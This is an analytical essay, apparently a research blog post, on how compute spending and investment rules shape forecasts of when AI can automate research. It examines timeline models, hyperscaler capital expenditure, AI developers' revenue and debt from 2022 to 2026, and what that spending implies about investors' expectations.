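In forecasts by Whitfill and colleagues, the slowdown in computing growth that OpenAI projects delays AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven at 80%. The forecasts hold growth after 2030 at the rate projected for 2029–2030, so computing falls further behind each year than it would without the slowdown.

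The size of these delays depends on an assumption that the illustration left out, which is that algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments. In the long run,

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to research compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. At that value, if compute growth rises by one percentage point, algorithmic efficiency grows about 0.95 points faster and effective compute about 1.95 points faster.

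Putting that ratio into the illustration, with chips improving 1.4-fold a year, changes the dates dramatically for anyone who isn't increasing spending:

| Spending | Algorithms improve regardless | Algorithms depend on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 6.4 years | 14.0 years |
| Grows 1.5 times a year | 5.0 years | 6.4 years |
| Doubles every year | 4.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Triples every year, up to the ceiling | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

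With constant spending, algorithmic progress drops from threefold to about 1.4-fold a year. Fast revenue growth still brings the arrival date nearly as early as foresight does, but a stall in revenue now delays it far more. The calculation assumes that algorithms adjust immediately, whereas Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment has a half-life of some months when computing grows fast and somewhat longer in a slowdown.

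Another weak point is the estimate of how time horizons respond to computing, which rests on only 30 data points. In those data, doubling the effective compute used for training lengthens the tasks AI can complete by about 37%. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for the weaker response at high levels of computing, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. That sensitivity to a slight curve in the trend is a good reason to trust the direction of the result more than the number of years.

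The starting trend is also out of date. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had noted a recent doubling time of about four months instead of seven, so the dates for month-long tasks are probably too late, with or without a slowdown.

### Forecasts that take computing as given

The AI Futures Project's own model doesn't base investment on foresight or revenue. Its developers specify how much computing power the leading AI company will have each year, as Cotra and Davidson did with spending, and the rest of the model uses those amounts as fixed inputs.

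Its 2025 revision moved the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a company's best programmers, from January 2027 to December 2031 with median parameters. A schedule with slower growth in computing and staff accounted for about one year of the delay. Another year came from counting the computing that experiments require, which the earlier version had left out. The largest part, about two years, came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

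When investment follows a calendar schedule, a delay in reaching one milestone can also slow the progress that follows. In a discussion of the model published with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a developer changed the assumptions about time horizons so that full automation of coding arrived around January 2040. Superintelligence followed about four years and two months later. A different change that put full automation of coding at almost the same date produced the same interval. The developer's best explanation for the slow progress was that computing power grows more slowly by then. If investors responded to AI's success instead, full automation of coding would be more likely to set off a surge in spending, whatever the year.

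Revenue entered the model in 2026, to help estimate how capable AI must be to take over the leading company's coding. In its update for the second quarter, the AI Futures Project estimates that the company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The developers guess how much the company will earn when AI can take over its coding, and use this relationship to work back to the capability required. In the model, a company that earns more still doesn't buy more chips.

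They also use the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. One developer's median guesses are a twofold speed-up now, a gain that doubles every five months, and a twentyfold speed-up when AI can replace the programmers. On these guesses, the gain (the speed-up minus one) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Spending doesn't appear in this calculation, although the trend it extends comes from years of rapidly growing investment.

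METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a similar schedule. Computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The sensitivity analysis varies the model's other parameters but keeps this schedule fixed, so it can't show whether spending affects the date. Of the parameters it varies, the date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate further tasks. However, Thomas Kwa, who built the model, lists a slowdown in computing and staff around 2030 among the things that could together postpone superhuman AI researchers beyond 2036.

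If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, computing can grow 2.6-fold a year while spending grows only about 1.7-fold. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the leading company's revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year. Even at fivefold, a company that invests 150% of its revenue today and increases spending 1.7-fold a year would be investing about 6% of its revenue three years later. Spending could grow this slowly if chip factories can't keep up or revenue growth soon falls, but with plenty of chips, a company that sets investment by revenue would buy far more than these schedules allow.

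One of the developers said in the update that they had become more optimistic about AI capex since last revising the schedule in December. A schedule also doesn't adjust when investor sentiment changes, a change that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* counts among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend before 2030.

These forecasts share assumptions about computing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's computing schedule after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project.

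### If AI does the research

AI that improves algorithms raises g, so the same multiple of spending saves less time. If AI researchers raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, spending 25 times as much would bring the date forward by 1.2 years instead of 2.2. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the majority of progress toward artificial general intelligence already comes from software.

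How far this weakens the link depends on what research needs. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which researchers contribute alongside computing. With their estimates,

growth of time horizon = constant × (1.31 × growth of computing + 0.64 × growth of research labor)

If computing grows fourfold a year and research staff 1.6-fold, halving the growth rate of computing slows progress by 43%. If AI systems doing research made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year, the same slowdown in computing would reduce progress by 28%. The 28% figure is probably too low, because these systems run on chips, and slower growth in computing would mean fewer AI researchers.

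METR's model gives labor less weight. At the midpoints of its ranges, automating 99% of research tasks multiplies effective labor by 100, but this speeds up research only about as much as a fourfold increase in computing. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, computing would increase that much in about a year and a half. Most of the parameters are educated guesses. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt they cite to measure how well labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. How well it can do so seems to me the most important unknown, because it determines whether a lab that runs short of money can keep making progress through better ideas.

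Some algorithms may also be useful only to companies with a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Start with both at 1. If algorithms improve 1,000-fold and training compute tenfold, capability rises 100-fold, compared with 10,000-fold if the two simply multiplied. With no further growth in computing, better algorithms would add nothing. They cite evidence that algorithmic progress has favored large training runs, though nobody suggests that the real relationship is this strict.

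Once AI has fully taken over research, the investment rule could matter very little or a great deal. The AI Futures Project asks whether better judgment about which experiments to run could keep progress accelerating without more computing. In 38% of its 2025 simulations, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. If the first took six months and each later one took 70% as long as the one before, all of them would take 20 months (ignoring physical limits), too little time for a company to order and build a large data center. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so ten doublings would take 13 years if the first took six months, and extra chips would make a large difference. Another reason for delay, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, is that even fully automated research may be hard to divide among many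 AI researchers working in parallel.

Labs could also bring the arrival date forward without raising more money. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Using all of it for one run would make that run ten times larger, which equals 1.6 years of progress at a rate of 4.2-fold per year. A lab can do this only once, and it would have to stop its experiments during the run.

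## What was spent, earned and borrowed from 2022 to 2026

In the earlier example, companies whose spending grew at least 2.2-fold a year reached transformative AI as early as investors with perfect foresight did. The hyperscalers have come close to that pace only in 2026. Their capital expenditure barely changed between 2022 and 2023, rose by half in 2024, and has more than tripled since.

### Five companies' capital spending

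Wachter and Wachter took most of these figures, in billions of dollars, from the companies' annual reports and forecasts:

| | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
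| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

(The 2023 shares assume that GDP and investment were midway between their 2022 and 2024 levels.)

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Shares of GDP are useful for comparing the size of investment booms, but they don't measure what AI adds to the US economy, because the companies spend worldwide and import much of the hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds that, for these reasons, the AI boom contributed less to US growth in 2025 than the headline investment figures suggest.

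The companies also count spending differently. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the 2025 row leaves out months when spending was rising fast. Microsoft and Meta include some lease payments, while Oracle excludes chips that its customers supply. Amazon's total includes warehouses. Amazon also accounts for the whole decline in 2023, when the other four companies' combined spending rose from $91 billion to $97 billion. Including privately held xAI and four smaller cloud companies would add about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025.

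These differences greatly affect growth rates. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, November 2025) forecast that the five companies would spend about $602 billion in 2026, up 36% from 2025. That implies about $443 billion for 2025, 16% more than the table shows.

The 2026 total has risen since Wachter and Wachter compiled it. After the third-quarter results, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gave the year's capex as more than $720 billion for the four largest companies, compared with $690 billion in the table. Adding Oracle's $65 billion gives about $785 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. This total is 106% higher than the table's figure for 2025 and 77% higher than Chalfin and Pugh's.

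Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a similar consensus of about $800 billion for American hyperscalers. Goldman notes that this figure excludes private and Asian companies and includes some spending unrelated to AI. The IEEE Communications Society (2025) put AI's share of planned 2026 capex at about 75%.

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated the companies' spending. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast that the five companies would spend $632 billion in 2029. They passed that amount in 2026. The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026) reports that, after the first quarter of 2026, S&P forecast $1 trillion by 2029. By August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, although that figure also includes SpaceX.

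S&P Global Market Intelligence published the latest long-range figure on December 2, 2026. Analysts now expect the five companies to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, up from the $5.3 trillion they expected in August, according to a Chinese press account, 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If the companies spend $785 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, the remaining $3.9 trillion implies growth of only about 9% a year after that. Analysts therefore still expect the surge to end soon, as they did in each of the last two years.

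### What AI developers earned

Anthropic's filings for its share sale give the clearest view of an AI developer's accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Adding each period's operating loss to its revenue, or subtracting its operating profit, gives the company's total operating costs:

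| | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $4.5 billion | about $12.5 billion | 2.8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.35 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 0.92 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 1.03 |

The revenue figure for 2025 is an estimate from the company's half-year growth, its third quarter and its annualized revenue of about $9 billion at the end of the year. The costs follow from an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, took from the company's prospectus. (Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was much larger, at $42 billion, but according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, $34 billion of that was an accounting charge.)

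Third-quarter costs include $5.0 billion for computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. They also include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, the ratio would again be 0.92.

OpenAI publishes less, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $25 billion in February 2026. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which would be about twice its revenue at that pace, or equal to its revenue if sales doubled during the year. In 2025 it spent about $17 billion on computing. Its revenue that year was presumably below $25 billion, so the ratio of computing spending to revenue was about 0.7 or higher.

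Both companies have promised to spend far more in later years. Parekh (2026), writing in the newsletter *AI*, puts OpenAI's computing plans at $750 billion. Anthropic's obligations total $900.9 billion and run until 2045. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter pace, but the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is only slightly more than one year's revenue.

### Counting each dollar once

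Anthropic's cost-to-revenue ratios are upper limits on its reinvestment ratio, because operating costs include salaries and the computing used to serve current customers, and only some of the money goes toward better models.

Hyperscalers' AI revenue is hard to estimate because, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, the companies don't report AI sales separately, and conventional services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. IEEE ComSoc puts worldwide cloud revenue at $102.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025, or about $410 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 65% of the market, which comes to $267 billion. Their combined capex was $288 billion in 2025, and 75% of that is $216 billion.

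| AI's share of the three companies' cloud revenue | AI cloud revenue | AI capex divided by AI cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One half | $133 billion | 1.6 |
| One third | $89 billion | 2.4 |
| One fifth | $53 billion | 4.0 |

Google and Microsoft also earn money from AI in search advertising and office software, which would lower these ratios by an unknown amount.

Adding the developers' figures to the hyperscalers' would count some money twice, because the rent that Anthropic pays Amazon covers chips that already appear in Amazon's capex. A ratio for the whole industry should therefore leave out rent and count only final users' payments as revenue. Wachter and Wachter explain that when a hyperscaler rents capacity from a smaller cloud company, it records the rent as an operating expense, so capex counts the chips only once.

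A rough estimate of AI capex in 2026 is $590 billion, which is 75% of $785 billion. Users will pay Anthropic about $50 billion this year if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, and they will pay OpenAI at least $25 billion. For the industry's ratio of AI capex to user payments for AI to be as low as one, users would have to pay hyperscalers another $515 billion directly for AI. In late 2025 the whole world was paying about $410 billion a year for cloud services of every kind, so the ratio is almost certainly well above one.

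That doesn't make the investment a loss, because a data center that opens in December earns almost nothing in the year when most of its cost is incurred, and capex that doubles every year will always look large next to revenue from older equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that at current prices and usage, the services from new AI data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. The assumption most open to doubt is that prices and usage will stay high as capacity multiplies.

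### Who paid the difference

Until 2025, the hyperscalers paid for the boom mostly out of their existing businesses. The cash-flow and debt figures here for 2023 and 2025 are the ones Fortune reported in December 2025:

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $150 billion | $381 billion | about $785 billion |
| Cash from operations | $378 billion | $577 billion | less than capex |
| Capex as a share of that cash | 40% | 66% | over 100% |
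| Free cash flow (cash left after capex) | $228 billion | $196 billion | below zero |
| Debt at the end of the year | $356 billion | $433 billion | — |

Debt rose by $77 billion in two years, but cash from operations rose faster, so the debt became easier to carry. In *The Price of Intelligence* (August 2026), S&P Global's researchers still thought the build-out lacked the kind of financing that had made the dot-com boom fragile. They thought the main risk was a switch from cash to debt before the returns had justified the spending.

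That switch seems to have begun. By late October, according to 金融界, analysts expected capex to exceed operating cash flow in each financial year from 2026 to 2028. After the third-quarter results, they added $189 billion to their capex forecasts for those three years but only $102 billion to their cash-flow forecasts. ChannelWise reports that S&P's rating analysts don't expect free cash flow to recover until 2029.

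Bonds have covered part of the gap. The DESK reports that American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025. Analysts now expect the five companies' net debt (debt minus cash) to reach $311 billion in 2027, up from the $231 billion they expected in August. The debt is growing fast, but even $311 billion is less than four months of capex at the rate forecast for 2027.

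(The forecasts don't fit together perfectly. Analysts expect net debt to fall to $285 billion in 2028, although they also expect free cash flow to be negative that year. The companies would have to sell shares or other assets to do both, or the averages may come from different groups of analysts.)

Leases are growing even faster than bonds at some companies. In June 2025, Microsoft had signed $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet started. By March 2026 the figure was $196.6 billion. Little of this appears in capex yet, and the part that covers building rent may never appear there. A forecaster who looks only at capex would miss some of the commitment to future capacity.

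AI developers have relied much more on shareholders. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion from private investors in May and about $93.5 billion in November by selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. The total is nearly five times its revenue in the first nine months of the year. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion from a share sale in June.

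Lenders have also financed Anthropic, though mostly with a larger company backing the debt. The chip designer Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that investors committed for Anthropic's chips. The largest part of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without backing pays 8.5%. Epoch AI cautions that Broadcom's backing explains only part of the difference, because the lenders with backing are also repaid first.

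Anthropic spends some of its shareholders' money on renting chips from the hyperscalers, which receive it as ordinary revenue. Outside investors therefore fund part of the capex that the hyperscalers pay for "from cash flow".

The effect is still modest. Anthropic's total costs for 2026 should be about $52 billion if the fourth quarter resembles the third, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing. Even if all of that went to the five hyperscalers, it would equal about 13% of their capex. The two developers' spending matters much more for future sales. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have contracts for $2.5 trillion of revenue they have yet to earn, and Anthropic and OpenAI account for 40% of it. If the two developers couldn't pay, these four companies would lose about $1 trillion of expected revenue after building much of the capacity.

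### Dollars and computing power

AI arrival dates depend on how much computing power the money buys. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Capacity grew fastest in the year when capex didn't grow. Companies presumably bought AI chips with money that would otherwise have gone to ordinary servers and other projects. They can't keep shifting money this way for long, because most of the budget already goes to AI.

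From 2024 to 2026, capex at the five largest companies grew 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year, depending on whose definitions are used. The computing power of chips sold worldwide grew 2.5-fold a year, so each dollar of capex corresponded to 35–45% more new computing power than a dollar spent a year earlier, close to the 40% that Nesov assumed. The comparison is rough because the chip sales include those to other buyers, and the five companies' capex also pays for buildings, power and warehouses.

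Growth in the total stock of chips takes time to follow growth in sales. Suppose sales grew sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, and that buyers kept all their chips running:

| | Chips sold that year (2022 = 1) | Chips in use at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 7 | — |
| 2024 | 15 | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 2026 | 93.8 | 153 | 2.6-fold |

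The 3.3-fold growth estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite fits the earlier part of this period better than the present. Extending it into 2027 in a timeline model would probably overestimate the amount of computing, even though dollar spending has sped up.

### What each investment rule predicted

The four kinds of rule made different predictions about these figures, and none got all of them right:

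| Rule | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Davidson: once investors wake up, world spending on computing grows 22% a year | Five-firm capex grew 51% in 2024, 69% in 2025 and about 77–106% in 2026 |
| Foresighted optimization | Spending jumps to trillions of dollars immediately, ahead of revenue | Spending ran ahead of revenue but stayed below $0.5 trillion in 2025 |
| Revenue-driven reinvestment | Investment stays at a constant multiple of revenue | Anthropic's ratio fell by more than half, while hyperscalers' capex took a rising share of their cash |
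| Investing in steps | Companies expand, wait for the results, then decide whether to continue | Some contracts have exits, but total spending hasn't paused |

Davidson's figure is far too low for total spending, although he and Cotra predicted the cost of the largest training run well. Total spending also includes computing for experiments and customers, which forecasts for the largest run leave out. Davidson based the 22% on how fast industry could expand, so his error also suggests that chip and data center supply can respond to demand much faster than he thought.

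In the foresighted models, investment comes before revenue, as it has in reality. Anthropic planned its data centers before it had the revenue to pay for them, and the industry as a whole invests several times what users pay. But the models' spending is far too high. *GATE*'s planner would have spent $25 trillion in 2025, and even the cautious version of DICE-AI puts spending at about $4 trillion, ten times what the five companies spent. The timing also differs, because a planner with perfect foresight makes its biggest increase at the start, whereas real spending has grown by a larger percentage each year. Such a planner would also never need to revise its plans, but the four largest companies' expected spending for 2026 rose by at least $30 billion during the year.

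A constant reinvestment ratio would have overpredicted Anthropic's spending. At the 2025 ratio of 2.8, its costs for the first nine months of 2026 would have been about $93 billion, but they were $34.5 billion. Revenue grew too quickly for spending to keep up, which is also why the company had to rent expensive computing at short notice. A constant ratio may fit OpenAI better, since its planned spending on computing tripled and its revenue may have grown at a similar pace.

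The same rule predicts too little investment when applied to the hyperscalers' cash flow. If they had kept investing 40% of it, as they did in 2023, they would have invested about $230 billion in 2025 and a little over $300 billion in 2026. A shortage of cash didn't hold them back in 2023 or 2025, since they had around $200 billion left after capex in each of those years. Their ratio of capex to AI revenue may well have fallen in 2026, because capex roughly doubled while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose twelvefold, but outsiders can't check this without separate AI sales figures.

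The forward-looking revenue rule fits better. In the earlier example, a company following it committed 5.4 times its current revenue, and Anthropic's $50 billion plan was at least 5.6 times its annualized revenue when the company announced it. The example's numbers were arbitrary, so the close match is partly luck, but a rule based on current revenue alone would need its ratio to fall from above five in November 2025 to about one a year later.

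Worldwide sales of AI computing have grown much faster than the 1.5-fold a year that Epoch AI's forecast of stepwise expansion implied for OpenAI. But worldwide totals are a poor test of whether individual companies expand in steps, because companies would pause at different times and the total could still rise smoothly.

Contracts are more informative, and Anthropic's are mixed. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or can be ended by one side, almost all of them falling after September 2027. The filing put total commitments at $895.4 billion at the time. Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and the right to give notice begins in January 2027 for one and in March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX could therefore withdraw its capacity before Anthropic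 receives the replacements it has ordered.

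## What the spending reveals about investors' expectations

Companies seldom publish what they expect AI to earn. When Amazon said it would invest about $200 billion in 2026, its chief executive predicted a strong long-term return without saying how strong. Outsiders can still infer part of what companies expect from how much they buy, an approach economists call revealed preference.

In an earlier example, a $30,000 chip had to earn $12,000 a year to be worth buying. Anyone who buys such a chip to make a profit must expect it to earn at least that much, so purchases reveal the minimum that buyers expect. They reveal a maximum only if the buyer could have bought more. A company that stops at 100,000 chips by choice expects the next one to earn too little, whereas a company that stops because Nvidia has sold out or its lenders refuse may still expect more chips to be worth buying.

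*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts capital investment among the useful inputs to AI forecasts because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. But investors can bet on AI profits without expecting transformative AI. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that AI companies could become very profitable by doing people's work slightly more cheaply, with little effect on economic growth.

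### From $2.5 trillion of spending to a 2.7-fold gain

Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI must have become to justify what the five hyperscalers are spending. In their model, the AI sector's output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where z is productivity and K is capital. Companies buy capital until the last dollar's worth yields just enough to cover the required return r and depreciation δ, so

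best capital stock = z × ((1/3) / (r + δ))^1.5

If productivity z doubles, companies want twice as much capital. As long as r and δ stay the same, they cancel out of a before-and-after comparison, so the capital stock grows by the same proportion as productivity.

The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this merely replaced the 25% of capital that wears out each year, so the stock was worth $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion. Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. In the calculation, companies jump to their new stock in the first year and only replace what wears out in the next three:

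$2,452 billion = (new stock − 0.75 × $620 billion) + 3 × 0.25 × new stock

The new stock is about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times the old one, so some of the spending will lose money if AI-sector productivity rose less than 2.7-fold.

With a required return of 15%, each dollar of capital has to yield 40 cents a year, and in the model capital receives a third of the sector's output. A capital stock of $1,670 billion therefore requires about $2.0 trillion of output a year, compared with $0.74 trillion before the boom. Wachter and Wachter give $2.34 trillion at one point, but that doesn't match their parameters. The $2.0 trillion covers everything the five companies' capital produces, including advertising and retail, because the pre-boom capital stock of $620 billion includes Amazon's warehouses.

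The 2.7 is sensitive to several assumptions. Wachter and Wachter calculated the 15% depreciation case themselves, and the others follow from their formulas:

| Assumption | Implied gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 2.7-fold |
| Capital loses 15% a year instead of 25% | 2.2-fold |
| Spending arrives year by year, as in the actual figures and forecasts | 3.5-fold |
| Required return falls from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2-fold |
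| Required return rises from 15% to 25% | 3.8-fold |

The timing matters because chips bought in 2027 have had less time to wear out. The original calculation, applied to each company separately, gives gains ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

### A gain that has already happened

Wachter and Wachter assume that all the spending through 2027 is a response to a productivity gain that occurred before 2024. They set the chance of another jump in productivity close to zero until 2028, when it rises to 50% a year, and companies in their model don't foresee this change. They admit that this is unrealistic, and that the implied gain would be somewhat smaller if companies were partly investing in advance.

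Their equations show how much smaller. If a company thinks there is a chance p that productivity will be G times higher next year, it multiplies its capital stock by

((1 − p) + p × G^(2/3))^1.5

Each of these combinations would justify the same 2.7-fold increase in capital:

| Gain so far | Chance of another gain next year | Size of that gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 0% | — |
| 2.4-fold | 10% | 2.4-fold |
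| 1.9-fold | 50% | 1.9-fold |
| None | 50% | 4.9-fold |
| None | 10% | 33-fold |

The spending is therefore equally consistent with a company whose productivity has nearly tripled and that expects no further gain, and with one that has seen no gain but is betting on an enormous one. The 2.7 figure isn't enough to tell whether companies are investing with foresight or reacting to results. A company making that bet would also need better odds in reality than in this version of the model, which assumes that companies can turn unwanted chips back into cash at full value, less depreciation.

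Productivity data can help distinguish these cases. If the whole gain came first, the sector's output should have risen 93% immediately, before any new chips arrived. But Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom appears in investment data and not yet in productivity data. This suggests that a good part of the spending is in anticipation of future gains.

### Five points of growth, or fifty-eight

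For the years after 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume that AI productivity has a 50% chance of rising another 2.7-fold in 2029 and an independent 50% chance of doing so in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra output by 2030 | AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion a year |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion a year |
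| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion a year |

(The introduction to the paper puts growth in the singularity scenario at about 40 points, but the abstract and the detailed results both give 58.)

The extra output averages 26% when weighted by probability. Only the 5% in the moderate scenario comes from observed and forecast spending, while the rest depends on assumed 50% probabilities. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they cite the wide range of published forecasts. That choice is a reasonable way to describe ignorance, but it doesn't show what the companies believe.

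Even 5% is a lot compared with Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, the companies are making a very expensive mistake. But 5% over seven years is far below the 23% growth in a single year that *GATE* produces. The spending shows that investors expect AI to be a huge industry, but not necessarily that they expect it to transform the economy.

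In the moderate scenario, yearly investment falls by about 60% from the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027, because companies have reached the capital stock they wanted and only need to maintain it. A steep fall in investment around 2029 therefore wouldn't prove that the boom had been a bubble.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer expected growth from share prices. The American stock market's dividend yield is about 1%, and they assume investors require an 8% return, so investors must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth in the AI sector. This is the weakest step in the paper, because it attributes the growth investors expect from all large American companies to AI alone.

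### Why spending sped up

With the usual adjustment costs, a company that suddenly wants more capital buys the most at first and then tapers off. Wachter and Wachter note that AI spending instead started lower and grew, and they leave the explanation to future research.

The size of the discrepancy is easy to see with a rule that they use for later years, in which companies close a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want each year. The middle column spends the same $2,452 billion in response to one gain before 2024. The last column works backward from actual spending to the capital that companies would have had to want:

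| | Actual or forecast spending | Spending after a single gain | Capital wanted, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | $664 billion | 1.3 times |
| 2025 | $381 billion | $621 billion | 2.1 times |
| 2026 | $755 billion | $593 billion | 4.0 times |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion | $574 billion | 5.9 times |

If companies adjust this slowly, they must have raised their targets every year, and by 2027 they want nearly six times the capital they had in 2022. This implies a nearly sixfold gain in productivity too, so the acceleration affects the size of the estimate as well as its timing.

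Repeated good news would explain the rising targets. Analysts and companies have kept raising their spending forecasts, which they wouldn't need to do if everyone had understood a single gain in 2024. But forecasts of AI itself don't follow the same pattern. On Metaculus, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 was already above 95% by the fall of 2023, before capex took off. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that 17 of 30 major release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 moved the site's median date for general AI earlier, and 13 moved it later. If good news drove the acceleration in spending, it was probably news about customers.

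**Revenue feedback** fits Microsoft quite well. In early 2026, its annualized AI revenue was $37 billion, up 123% in a year, while its quarterly capex was up 84%. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI use also grew, with text processed through the marketplace OpenRouter up about 23-fold in the year to September 2026. The paper also measures how closely American companies' share prices follow AI use. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure later increase their capital spending by about 9% more. This links investment to actual use of AI, but through share prices, which also reflect what investors expect.

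Total spending can also speed up when companies commit in steps, with each success justifying a bigger one. But companies investing this way should keep their commitments short. Alphabet seems more confident than cautious. Its leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centers, rose from $58.5 billion to $75.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it can't cancel them during their terms, which mostly run from one to 25 years.

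**Supply limits** could make spending accelerate even after a single gain. If companies wanted all the new capital in 2024 but chip factories and power companies could deliver only a little at first, spending would rise as suppliers expanded. The backlog of orders would be largest at the start and then shrink, but Microsoft's and Alphabet's commitments to future leases were still growing in 2026. Shortages have raised prices, though. The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* cites a BlackRock estimate that memory chips cost 17 times as much in May 2026 as a year earlier. Meta gave higher component prices as the main reason for raising its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion.

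Growing customer demand, combined with slow supply, seems the best explanation for the shape of the spending. A slowdown in AI revenue would be a good test. If spending responds to revenue, new orders would fall within a few months, but they would hold up for longer if companies were still working through a backlog from 2024.

### Should transformative AI raise interest rates?

Capital spending shows what a few companies expect, while bond prices reflect the views of many more investors, most of whom have no AI product to promote.

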